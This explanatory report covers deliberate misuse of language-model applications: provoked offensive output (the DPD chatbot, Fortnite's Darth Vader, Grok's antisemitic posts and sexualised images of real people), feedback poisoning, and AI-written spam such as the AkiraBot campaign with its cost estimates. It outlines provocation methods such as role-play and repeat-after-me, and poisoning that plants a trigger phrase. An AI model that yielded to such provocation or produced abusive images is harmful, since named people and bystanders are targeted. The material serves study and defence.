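# Deliberate misuse of language-model applications: provoked offensive output, poisoned feedback, spam and disinformation

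## What is deliberate misuse of a language-model application, and what kinds are there?

Deliberate misuse of a language-model application means using a product built on a language model, such as a support chatbot, a writing tool or a game character, in a way the user knows is harmful or forbidden. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The prompt is the text that goes into the model. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer builds the application on top of the model. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user is the person who types.

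These roles can overlap. OpenAI observed in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that the "user" of its service may be a developer or a member of the public using that developer's application. Someone who wants to send spam can sign up as a developer and build an application solely for that purpose.

A developer usually steers the model with a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful financial assistant", which the application places before the user's message. The model receives both as one run of text, so the user's message can compete with the developer's rules. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

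### Training, and where ratings enter

Providers train a model in stages, which Vassilev and colleagues illustrate with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. In pre-training, the provider feeds the model a huge amount of raw internet text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word better. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of ideal answers. People then compare possible answers, and the provider trains a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the provider uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This use of people's comparisons is a form of preference tuning, which is further training that makes a model more likely to give answers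 people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly.

Many chat products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and a company may add those ratings, users' corrections, or whole conversations to its training data. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can poison preference tuning as well as pre-training, since companies may deliberately gather preference data from many people. Preference data is also much smaller than the internet text used for pre-training, so each dishonest entry makes up a larger share of it.

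A language model's parameters normally stay fixed between rounds of training. A user who abuses a chatbot for an hour changes the model's input, but the model itself stays the same unless someone later trains it on the conversation.

### Misuse, accident and error

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, defines misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to help with actions that may cause harm, and includes attacks on the systems themselves. It excludes accidents, as well as malfunctions with no discernible person behind them. Vassilev and colleagues similarly exclude flaws such as inaccuracy when no adversary is involved.

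People have submitted false material to courts because a chatbot invented it and they failed to check it. They were careless but did not intend any abuse, so this is not deliberate misuse. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents by cause and attributed the court cases to hallucination, meaning that a system presents false claims as fact, together with improper use.

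Offensive text doesn't prove misuse either. A novelist may need dialogue for a bigot, and a moderator may paste in slurs for a model to classify. A model can also produce abusive text that nobody asked for. OpenAI admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model, less aggressively than it might have, because it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artefact.

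Intent is hard to establish from the outside. Marchal and colleagues call their inferences about motive an educated guess, and they found a good deal of behaviour in a grey zone, such as mass-produced low-quality articles or campaign material not disclosed as synthetic. Much of this behaviour did not violate any tool's terms of service. A playwright and someone collecting screenshots may send identical prompts asking for a racist monologue.

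### Three kinds of misuse

Three kinds of deliberate misuse recur in everyday applications. Offensive triggering means provoking an application into hateful, sexual or otherwise offensive output. Feedback poisoning means giving dishonest ratings, corrections or conversations so that a model trained on them changes in the way the attacker wants. The third kind is generating spam or disinformation to use outside the application. Spam is unwanted text that people send or publish in bulk, usually for money. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive.

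| Kind | What the abuser wants | Who suffers | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive triggering | Amusement, gratification, or a screenshot that embarrasses the company | The company, and the people whom the text insults if it spreads; sometimes nobody outside the session | No |
| Feedback poisoning | A lasting change in what the model tells other people | Later users of the retrained model | Yes, if the feedback enters training and has an effect |
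| Spam or disinformation generation | Usable text, often in bulk | People who receive or read it, mostly outside the application | No |

Provoking offensive output and generating spam or disinformation are normally one-off misuse because their effect on the model ends with the session, even if the text lasts longer. Feedback poisoning is intended to influence the next round of training.

Some cases belong to two kinds. Offensive triggering becomes poisoning when a system learns from the abuse, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. When NIST announced an earlier edition of its taxonomy in January 2024, it gave a hypothetical example in which an attacker inserts many instances of inappropriate language into conversation records, and a chatbot trained on them treats such language as normal and uses it with customers. Poisoning can also spread disinformation. Marchal and colleagues classify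 as poisoning an episode in which researchers planted misinformation in the memory of BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot from Meta. Hateful text produced in bulk is both offensive output and spam. The survey *LLM Harms* (2025) cites research in which large batches of prompts yielded 100,000 hateful tweets for $10. A developer handling a case that belongs to two kinds urgently needs to find out whether any of the material reached training data, because banning the user will not remove it.

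### What OpenAI expected and what it met

OpenAI began offering developers access to its models in June 2020. It had already spent years studying how people might use language models in influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shift opinion through deception. It designed its guidelines and misuse detection to address the dangers this research had suggested, which were misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its code-writing model.

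In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to use GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had not anticipated some of these purposes, and it had anticipated others but not expected them to be so prevalent. Its examples were spam promotions for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies, neither of which takes a government's resources or much skill.

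The early forecast also led OpenAI to cap the length of the text its models would return, because people in known influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of long-form generation then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to think that short content which amplifies a misleading story, or draws more engagement to it, could be the greater risk. Length caps don't prevent this kind of misuse, because a fake comment or an advertisement for a miracle cure fits under any cap that leaves a writing tool usable.

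OpenAI published no breakdown of the hundreds of actors, so readers cannot tell from its account whether medical spam outnumbered propaganda. The company could also count only the people it caught, and a covert political operation has more reason to hide than someone role-playing alone. The account is better evidence that the first list of threats was too narrow than of how common each abuse was.

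### How researchers divide the field

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce output that serves the attacker instead of the system's intended purpose. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information, and misuse enablement gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use.

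Under the NIST taxonomy, offensive triggering counts as misuse enablement when the user has to defeat a safeguard, and a prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. Feedback poisoning is mostly an integrity violation, although Vassilev and colleagues also describe poisoning training data so that a secret phrase works as a universal jailbreak. Spam and disinformation have no separate category. The taxonomy covers ways of breaking restrictions and does not specify which uses a provider should forbid. If a spammer asks for a product description and gets one without circumventing a safeguard, the taxonomy does not count it as an attack.

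The same taxonomy also lists attackers' capabilities. These include query access, the ability to send prompts to a model, and training data control, the ability to insert or alter some of the examples it learns from. Ordinary users have query access, and if a company trains on clicks from a rating button, each user also gains a tiny amount of training data control without breaking into anything.

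Sources use terms differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. The 2024 edition from NIST had different headings (evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse), and "abuse" there meant planting incorrect information in a web page or document that an AI system would absorb, not abusive behavior by users. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023) lists data poisoning as a threat alongside fraud and malware, and reserves "vulnerability" for jailbreaks and similar tricks that defeat a preventive measure and make an existing threat possible again.

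Marchal and colleagues collected 191 reported cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, using a manual search and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news. They divided the tactics into those that exploit what a system can do and those that compromise the system itself. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploitation, mostly of easily accessible features that required little technical expertise. The most common goal was influencing public opinion (27% of cases), followed by making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%).

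Under this division, generating spam or disinformation exploits a system, and feedback poisoning compromises it. Offensive triggering counts as exploitation if the user simply asks for the output, and as compromise if the user has to jailbreak the system. Almost all the compromises that Marchal and colleagues found were research demonstrations. They counted only two real-world cases, neither of which involved dishonest ratings: a tool that artists use to spoil their pictures as training material, and a chatbot that offered uncensored output.

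The real number of attacks is surely far higher than two, and Marchal and colleagues say that jailbreaks may go on without publicity. Someone who coaxes a slur out of a shop's chatbot rarely makes the news. The sample also leans towards faked voices and faces, with 49 of the 56 impersonation cases involving audio or video. Text appeared most often in tactics for scaling up and amplifying content, which is close to what a spammer or propagandist wants from a language model.

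The study by Li and colleagues is the closest to an update of this work. They took 499 incidents from two public databases whose entries are reviewed by people, and coded them by hand. Malicious use was the most common cause, present in 198 incidents, compared with 56 for hallucination and 19 for vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Most of the harm fell on people who had never used the system. But the malicious cases were largely deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of real people, and among systems that produce text, hallucination was the prominent cause. The overall share of incidents involving malicious use, about two in five, therefore overstates the role of malice in reported incidents with language models.

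### What the three kinds leave out

The largest omissions from these three kinds are fraud and cyberattack. Some fraud is also spam, such as a bulk message selling a worthless cure, but a scam that manipulates one victim for weeks has little to do with bulk messaging. Using a model to write malicious code or break into networks fits none of the three kinds.

Providers' own reports now cover these crimes at length. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) names covert influence operations, child exploitation, scams, spam and malicious cyber activity. By the October edition, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and it repeatedly found them adding AI to methods they already had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven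 areas of harm. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, lists them as hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence operations, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Only influence operations clearly match one of the three kinds. Offensive triggering and feedback poisoning are missing, probably because threat-intelligence teams look for organised adversaries rather than bored users entering crude prompts.

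*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of incidents, is consistent with this, though it covers AI of every sort. It groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. Of these, 18.2% fall in the category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 11.8% in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 11.1% in false or misleading information. These shares are rough because a language model assigned the labels, and on test cases at this level of detail it scored only 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. The dataset labels intent separately, so the 11.1% is not a count of disinformation.

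Such figures also don't show how likely any abuse is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Reporting is especially patchy for fraud. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), embarrassment or fear of further harm can keep individuals and institutions from reporting it.

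## How do people provoke applications into offensive output, and what harm follows?

Users seldom need technical skill to provoke an application into offensive output. Most provocation relies on ordinary abilities that developers want a language model to have, so it is hard to prevent without making the product worse for other users.

### Why provocation works

Pre-training teaches a model to continue a text the way similar texts continue. On internet forums, insults tend to follow insults, so a model is more likely to reply abusively to an abusive message than to a polite one. Providers train models not to do this, and a current model will usually answer an insult calmly. But models have to keep some of the tendency to match tone, because someone who gives a writing tool three cheerful paragraphs wants a fourth that is also cheerful.

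Models also repeat what users give them. A support chatbot has to read back an order number, and a writing tool has to keep some of the words in a sentence it corrects. A model can repeat an offensive word in the same way, sometimes in a reply that objects to it. Users of Microsoft's Tay exploited a "repeat after me" feature in 2016, according to O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a book chapter on language-model security.

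Users can also provoke offensive output through role-play. Models can speak as a pirate or a murderer without special preparation because their training text includes many novels and film scripts. A user can ask for a character who would say something offensive, and in a game the developer may already have asked the model to play one. Players would find a prim refusal from a villain odd, though the same refusal would suit a bank's help desk.

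The order of the text also matters. By the tenth message of a conversation, the developer's system prompt may be far back, while the user's latest request is at the end. Providers train models to give the developer's rules priority, but this doesn't always work. The model's earlier answers are also part of the text, so once it has made a mild joke at someone's expense, a harsher one is a smaller step. Preference tuning can add to the problem, because people tend to rate answers that do what they asked above those that don't. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, Musk told users that it had been "too compliant to user prompts".

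A model can produce offensive output without holding the view it expresses. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting someone shows that the preceding text made the insult probable, but without the earlier messages a reader can't tell how much provocation it took.

### A lost parcel and a film villain

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, tried to trace a missing parcel through the delivery company DPD's support chatbot. The chatbot could not find the parcel, pass him to a human or give him the call centre's number. Beauchamp told Sky News, in remarks reprinted by Barrhead News, that he got so frustrated that he "tried to find out what it actually could do". He asked it for a joke, and with little further prompting it wrote a poem about how useless DPD was and called the company the worst delivery firm in the world. After a few more prompts it swore.

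Beauchamp posted the exchange on X on 18 January, in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024). When TechInformed covered the story, the post had more than 25,000 likes and he still had no parcel. DPD replied that it had used AI successfully in its customer chat for several years and that an error had occurred after a system update.

Beauchamp provoked the chatbot only gently, and he requested most of the output he got. If DPD's explanation is right, its update contributed more than his ingenuity did. DPD had also given a customer with a real problem a tool that could neither solve it nor transfer him to someone who could. The insults targeted only the company, so this is among the least harmful public cases of provoked offensive output.

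The Fortnite case had more bystanders. At 7 a.m. US Eastern time on 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader, the villain of the *Star Wars* films, to its online shooting game. The character answered players' speech in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that by 8.30 people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what he ate. Vader repeated the swear word and called such vulgarity unbecoming, and the streamer's teammates whooped with laughter. Although the reply was disapproving and in character, it still gave the player a clip of Vader swearing.

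Epic said it had issued a fix within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. Other clips showed the character making offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes Fortnite's account as saying that one such remark was a reply to a particular prompt, and that the character should no longer respond to it that way. Players can keep trying new prompts because fixes of this sort block only one response at a time.

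In this case the players meant to cause trouble, and Epic contributed by letting a villain improvise to strangers in a game with many young players. The Jones family had approved the use of the voice because the actor wanted fans of all ages to keep hearing Vader, so a slur in that voice also wronged the family, though no one had aimed it at them.

Beauchamp acted out of frustration and curiosity, and Loserfruit seems to have wanted to make an audience laugh. Other people want the output for its own sake, like the users whom OpenAI caught role-playing racist fantasies with GPT-3. Journalists and researchers provoke applications to test whether a safeguard works, and they may have to obtain some forbidden output to prove that it fails. The worst motive is harassment, where the user chooses a real person as the target and uses the application to generate the abuse.

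### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok can reply publicly on X, the social network that Musk also owns, when a user mentions it in a post. Anything a user gets it to say there appears immediately under its own name.

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the same holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok produced a stream of antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to a letter to Musk in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour and endorsed violence against Jews.

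Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, notes that Grok produced the posts in answer to multiple user prompts, and Musk's remark about compliance placed the responsibility mainly on those users. In its formal explanation, quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI instead blamed an update that had brought deprecated (retired) instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that these instructions left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic and violent posts*, says that Grok directly mirrored the tone and content of posts on the platform. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model,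 as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports.

Here, a developer's instructions strengthened the model's tendency to continue a given tone. If xAI's account is correct, the hateful posts were input to Grok and did not change its parameters, so removing the instructions could end the episode without retraining.

The account is plausible, but it leaves out a lot. The line about politically incorrect claims was a deliberate choice and came before the faulty update, and outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of the old instructions. More than 100 repetitions in an hour also suggest that the system needed very little provoking. Users supplied some of the prompts, but most of the responsibility lies with xAI, even by its own explanation.

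### Sexualised images of real people

The largest case began five months later and involved images that users requested by typing to a chatbot. Grok opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). X users began giving Grok photographs of real people, including children, and asking it to undress them or put them in sexual poses.

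The counts measure different things. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. In remarks published by FIPA, a Canadian privacy association, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cited researchers who put Grok's output at well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour at one point. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

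For some of the people in the pictures, this was targeted harassment. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, had publicly criticised Musk and Grok before users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that her legal claim cites a video that she says showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. She did not use Grok in this episode, and no warning or setting inside it could have protected her.

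X blamed users from the start. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January statement from X's safety account that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and produce child abuse material. This was apparently the first case an AI company had brought against a user over its own system's output, according to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). By late November the company had been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence and had filed at least three such suits. It says it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics".

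Virginia's lawsuit gives a very different account of the developer's part, alleging that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. According to the suit, Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age. The companies also allegedly failed to act promptly when users openly traded ways around the remaining limits. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Vergnolle, citing press reports on internal documents, adds that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

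The users who wrote these requests are responsible for them, and some committed serious crimes, but that doesn't explain the scale. People with the same wishes could also use other companies' image tools, and Virginia argues that most major developers had built theirs to refuse. If so, the scale was mainly due to Musk's companies offering the editing with weak limits and putting it inside a social network, where users could easily find both pictures of strangers and an audience for the results.

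The first restrictions were partial. After the backlash, Grok let only paying users make or edit images, which according to Virginia's lawsuit "simply made that generation profitable". In mid-January X said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing, but the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the block applied only where such images are illegal. According to the lawsuit, people could still make them through Grok's separate app and website. Reuters found that Grok still sexualised people even when users said outright that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

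### What regulators have done so far

In the clearest regulatory finding, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced on 11 June 2026 that X and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law and had launched the image tool without proper safeguards. *PIPEDA Findings #2026-004* (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) considers, among other things, whether the companies had valid consent from the people in the pictures. The companies argued that users alone were responsible for the content. The commissioner rejected this and held that organisations which develop and sell an AI system remain accountable for how it handles personal information, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains.

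A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defence in a case that involved no misuse. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for its output, according to a University of Sydney commentary (2026).

The finding against X and xAI had limited force. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the commissioner can neither fine the companies nor issue a binding order. They launched the image tool in July 2025 but did not complete a privacy assessment of it until March 2026. The commissioner recommended suspending the tool until they could demonstrate safeguards. They refused, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits.

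Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom must still issue provisional findings and hear the company's reply before it can decide, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

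The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January 2026, under a law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under this law without mentioning Grok as a risk, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

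An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers must have adequate technical safeguards against such material before they put a system on the EU market, and so before any user can misuse it there. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing one.

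In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection law. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and argues in part that the companies misled the public about safeguards they said they had. In London, Asato is seeking an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making such images of her.

### Does output that only one person sees harm anyone?

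A common defence of provocation is that text or pictures seen only by the person who asked for them harm nobody. This is often true. If an adult at home gets a chatbot to swear, it is hard to name a victim. A developer who treated such sessions as dangerous would lose useful features and some goodwill, and the public would gain very little.

The defence fails when the output shows a real person. Someone who makes a sexual picture of a colleague has used her likeness without her consent, and she has reason to object even if the picture is never shared. British law reflects this. According to Ofcom (2026), it became illegal on 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. Previously, the offence was sharing such an image or threatening to. Possessing sexual images of children is already a crime, even if the images are artificially generated. The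 Canadian findings support the same view, since they classify a deepfake of an identifiable person as that person's personal information.

Platform regulation is still based on the older idea that harm starts with sharing. According to the same Ofcom statement, Britain's Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover what a chatbot generates in one-to-one exchanges, unless the output is pornographic or draws on an internet search. So Ofcom could investigate X, where the pictures spread, but not the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. A user can therefore commit an offence in a private session while the company that supplied the picture falls outside the regulator's main powers.

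Many sessions that look private later become public. Only Beauchamp saw his conversation with DPD's chatbot until he posted it. Loserfruit's teammates heard Vader as he spoke, and an audience saw the clip soon afterwards. A developer can't know when the application answers whether the user will share the result, and people who provoke a chatbot for a screenshot intend to. This matters little for insults aimed at the company, but the developer has to assume that someone else may read a slur or an invented accusation against a named person.

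Less visible readers include the workers whom companies pay to label toxic text to help build filters. OpenAI has called protecting these workers' mental health a challenge for the whole industry. If a company trains its model on the conversation, the output may also affect people who never saw it.

Some people also argue that acting out racist or violent fantasies with a chatbot makes the user more likely to mistreat others. That may be true of some users, but none of the four cases provides evidence for or against this, and the objections above don't depend on it.

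### How common is provocation?

The best-known measurements come from free research websites and are now a few years old. *ToxicChat* (Zi Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains about 10,000 messages that people sent to a public demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot. Human annotators, helped by an automatic filter, marked roughly 7% as toxic. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, and an OpenAI filter flagged about 5% of them. *WildChat* (Wenting Zhao and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep the text. At least one of two filters flagged just over 10% of the users' messages.

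Abuse may not have doubled between the second dataset and the third, because one figure counts conversations and the other counts messages. This difference alone can change the result a lot. If 2% of messages are abusive and abuse falls at random, a conversation with ten user messages has about an 18% chance of containing at least one abusive message (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real abuse comes in clusters, so the gap would be smaller, but nobody can convert one figure into the other without the full data.

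Filters add errors of their own. If 2% of messages are abusive, a filter that catches all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones will flag nearly 7% of all messages, and most of those will be harmless. So a rate from human labels and a rate from a filter can differ even on the same messages.

The definitions also fit offensive triggering poorly. A toxicity filter may flag erotic fiction between consenting characters, or a customer cursing at a chatbot over a lost parcel. It can miss a polite question designed to make a game character say something vile. OpenAI complained in 2022 that academic tests often removed the context of use, and that single outputs were hard to classify reliably even with its own data.

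Free research sites probably attract more people who want to test a chatbot's limits than a bank's help desk does, so none of these percentages is a forecast for a particular product. The Grok figures are even less suitable as forecasts. The 53% from AI Forensics is a share of pictures from one week of a scandal, and some of the people in them may have asked for the edit themselves. The count of 6,000 images an hour can't be compared with the total number of requests, because no total is given.

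## How are language models used to produce spam, and how much of it is there?

Before language models existed, a spammer could write one advertisement and copy it a million times, so the writing cost almost nothing per message. But filters easily recognise identical copies. A language model can write a million different advertisements, each with a detail about the recipient, for a few hundred dollars.

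### What a model changes for a spammer

The simplest spam filters store fingerprints of known spam and block messages that match. Spammers have long tried to avoid matches by swapping in synonyms, which often produces odd sentences. A language model can reword the whole message and keep it readable. The security company Barracuda found what look like such rewordings in a study of junk email with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seem to test several wordings to see which get past defences and attract clicks, much as marketers do.

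The machine-written emails in that study were also more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical errors. This helps senders who don't write the recipient's language well and makes clumsy English a less useful warning sign. Most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the study can't show how much models have improved spam in other languages.

Language models also make spam easier to personalize. Older bulk mail could insert a name into a fixed sentence, whereas a spammer can now use a model to write a message that mentions what a shop sells, based on the shop's website.

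It is hard to establish how much language models help spam get past filters. Teesside University describes a test of 63 phishing emails written with GPT-4, in which Yahoo let 10% through, Gmail 86% and Outlook 96%. These rates alone don't show that the emails got through because a model wrote them, since filters may also miss new phishing emails written by people.

### What a million messages cost

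Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI charges one rate per million input tokens and another per million output tokens.

Suppose a spammer wants a million messages to advertise a service at $30 a month. Each request contains 500 tokens of instructions and text about the recipient, and the model returns 150 tokens, or a little over 100 words. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of that model, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). At that price the text for the whole campaign costs:

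500 × $0.20 + 150 × $1.20 = $280

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be even cheaper. The price tracker *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed one host at $0.045 for input and $0.30 for output in October 2026. At those prices, the total would be $67.50.

Sending the messages costs far more than generating them with a language model. Filters block domains that send too much mail, so spammers have to keep buying new ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, estimate this expense at roughly one cent per email. That comes to $10,000 of the $10,280 total for a million emails, so the model accounts for less than 3%.

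If each customer pays for one month and then cancels, the spammer needs 343 customers to break even, a response rate of 0.034%, or about one in 2,900. If customers stay for three months, 115 are enough. Ten one-month customers would cover the cost of the text alone. These figures leave out refunds, payment fees and the spammer's own time, all of which raise the number of customers needed.

Paying people to write a million individual messages would cost far more: $75,000, at two minutes per message and the global average wage of $2.25 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use. Few spammers would have paid that, since they could copy one text for nothing. A language model therefore saves money mainly on varying and personalizing messages, which used to cost too much for mass mailing.

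Models may also reduce the work of delivering spam. Anthropic described a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI workflows to research and register domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and monitor for successes. The human operator mainly adjusted the workflows. An ordinary spammer could automate the same tasks, though the domains would still cost money.

### AkiraBot, from target list to contact form

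*AkiraBot*, an April 2025 report by the security company SentinelOne, documents one spam operation from end to end. The operation used a set of scripts, also called AkiraBot, to advertise a dubious search engine optimisation service, which promised to move websites up in search results. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* calls the service a scam and gives its price as about $30 a month.

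The operator chose a list of target websites, most of which belonged to small and medium-sized businesses that had used site builders such as Shopify, Wix or Squarespace. For each site, the program collected text from the pages and sent it with a message template to gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. The system prompt described the model as "a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages". The model returned a message that briefly described the business, so it read as if someone had looked at the site. The program then submitted the message through the site's contact form or live chat, using several methods to defeat CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to keep automated visitors out.

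SentinelOne counted more than 420,000 targeted domains across all the logs it recovered. Its count of successes comes only from files dated January 2025, which list more than 80,000 domains that the program successfully spammed and 11,000 failures, or about one failure for every seven successes. Dividing the 80,000 by the 420,000 would therefore not give a valid success rate. A success means that the site accepted the message, but the owner may never have read it. At the Luna prices above, writing one message for each of the 420,000 domains would cost about $118, which four customers' payments for one month would cover.

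OpenAI was well placed to notice the campaign because every version of the program used one of the same two API keys, codes that tie requests to a customer's account. Nothing in the prompt was offensive, and a single request for a friendly message to a bakery looks like ordinary marketing, but a long run of requests from one account that apply the same template to unrelated businesses looks much more like spam. The developer of a writing tool could search its accounts for this pattern, and a limit on requests per account would at least have slowed the operator down. OpenAI thanked SentinelOne for sharing its research and said it had disabled the key involved. The program's files date back to September 2024, so it had probably been running for months.

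Website owners had much less information, since each saw only the messages sent to their own site. A company that supplies chat windows to thousands of shops could compare messages across all of them, but the wording was different every time. SentinelOne considers the advertised web addresses the easiest thing to block, but the operator kept changing those too.

The operator may also have faked reviews. SentinelOne found many five-star reviews of the service on the review site Trustpilot, with similar themes but always different wording. The reviewers had typically posted one other review, between one and five days earlier. SentinelOne suspects that a language model wrote some of the five-star reviews but could not be certain.

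### How much spam do models write?

The main measurement for email comes from Barracuda's study with the two universities. The researchers had hundreds of thousands of unsolicited or malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, and trained detectors to recognise machine-written text. They assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they could count any detector flag on those emails as a false positive.

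By April 2025 the detector attributed 51% of spam to AI. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, the figure was 14%. The researchers regard both estimates as conservative because they used the most precise of three detectors. But Barracuda gives no number for the false-positive rate, which matters much more for the 14% figure than for the 51% figure.

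If *p* is the true share of machine-written emails, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written emails that it wrongly flags, then:

flagged share = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the detector catches 90% of machine-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 51% of spam, the true share is 54%, and if it flags 14% of business email compromise, the true share is just under 11%. If it wrongly flags 10% instead, the true shares are 51% and 5%. So the estimate for spam would hardly change, but false positives could account for most of the estimate for business email compromise.

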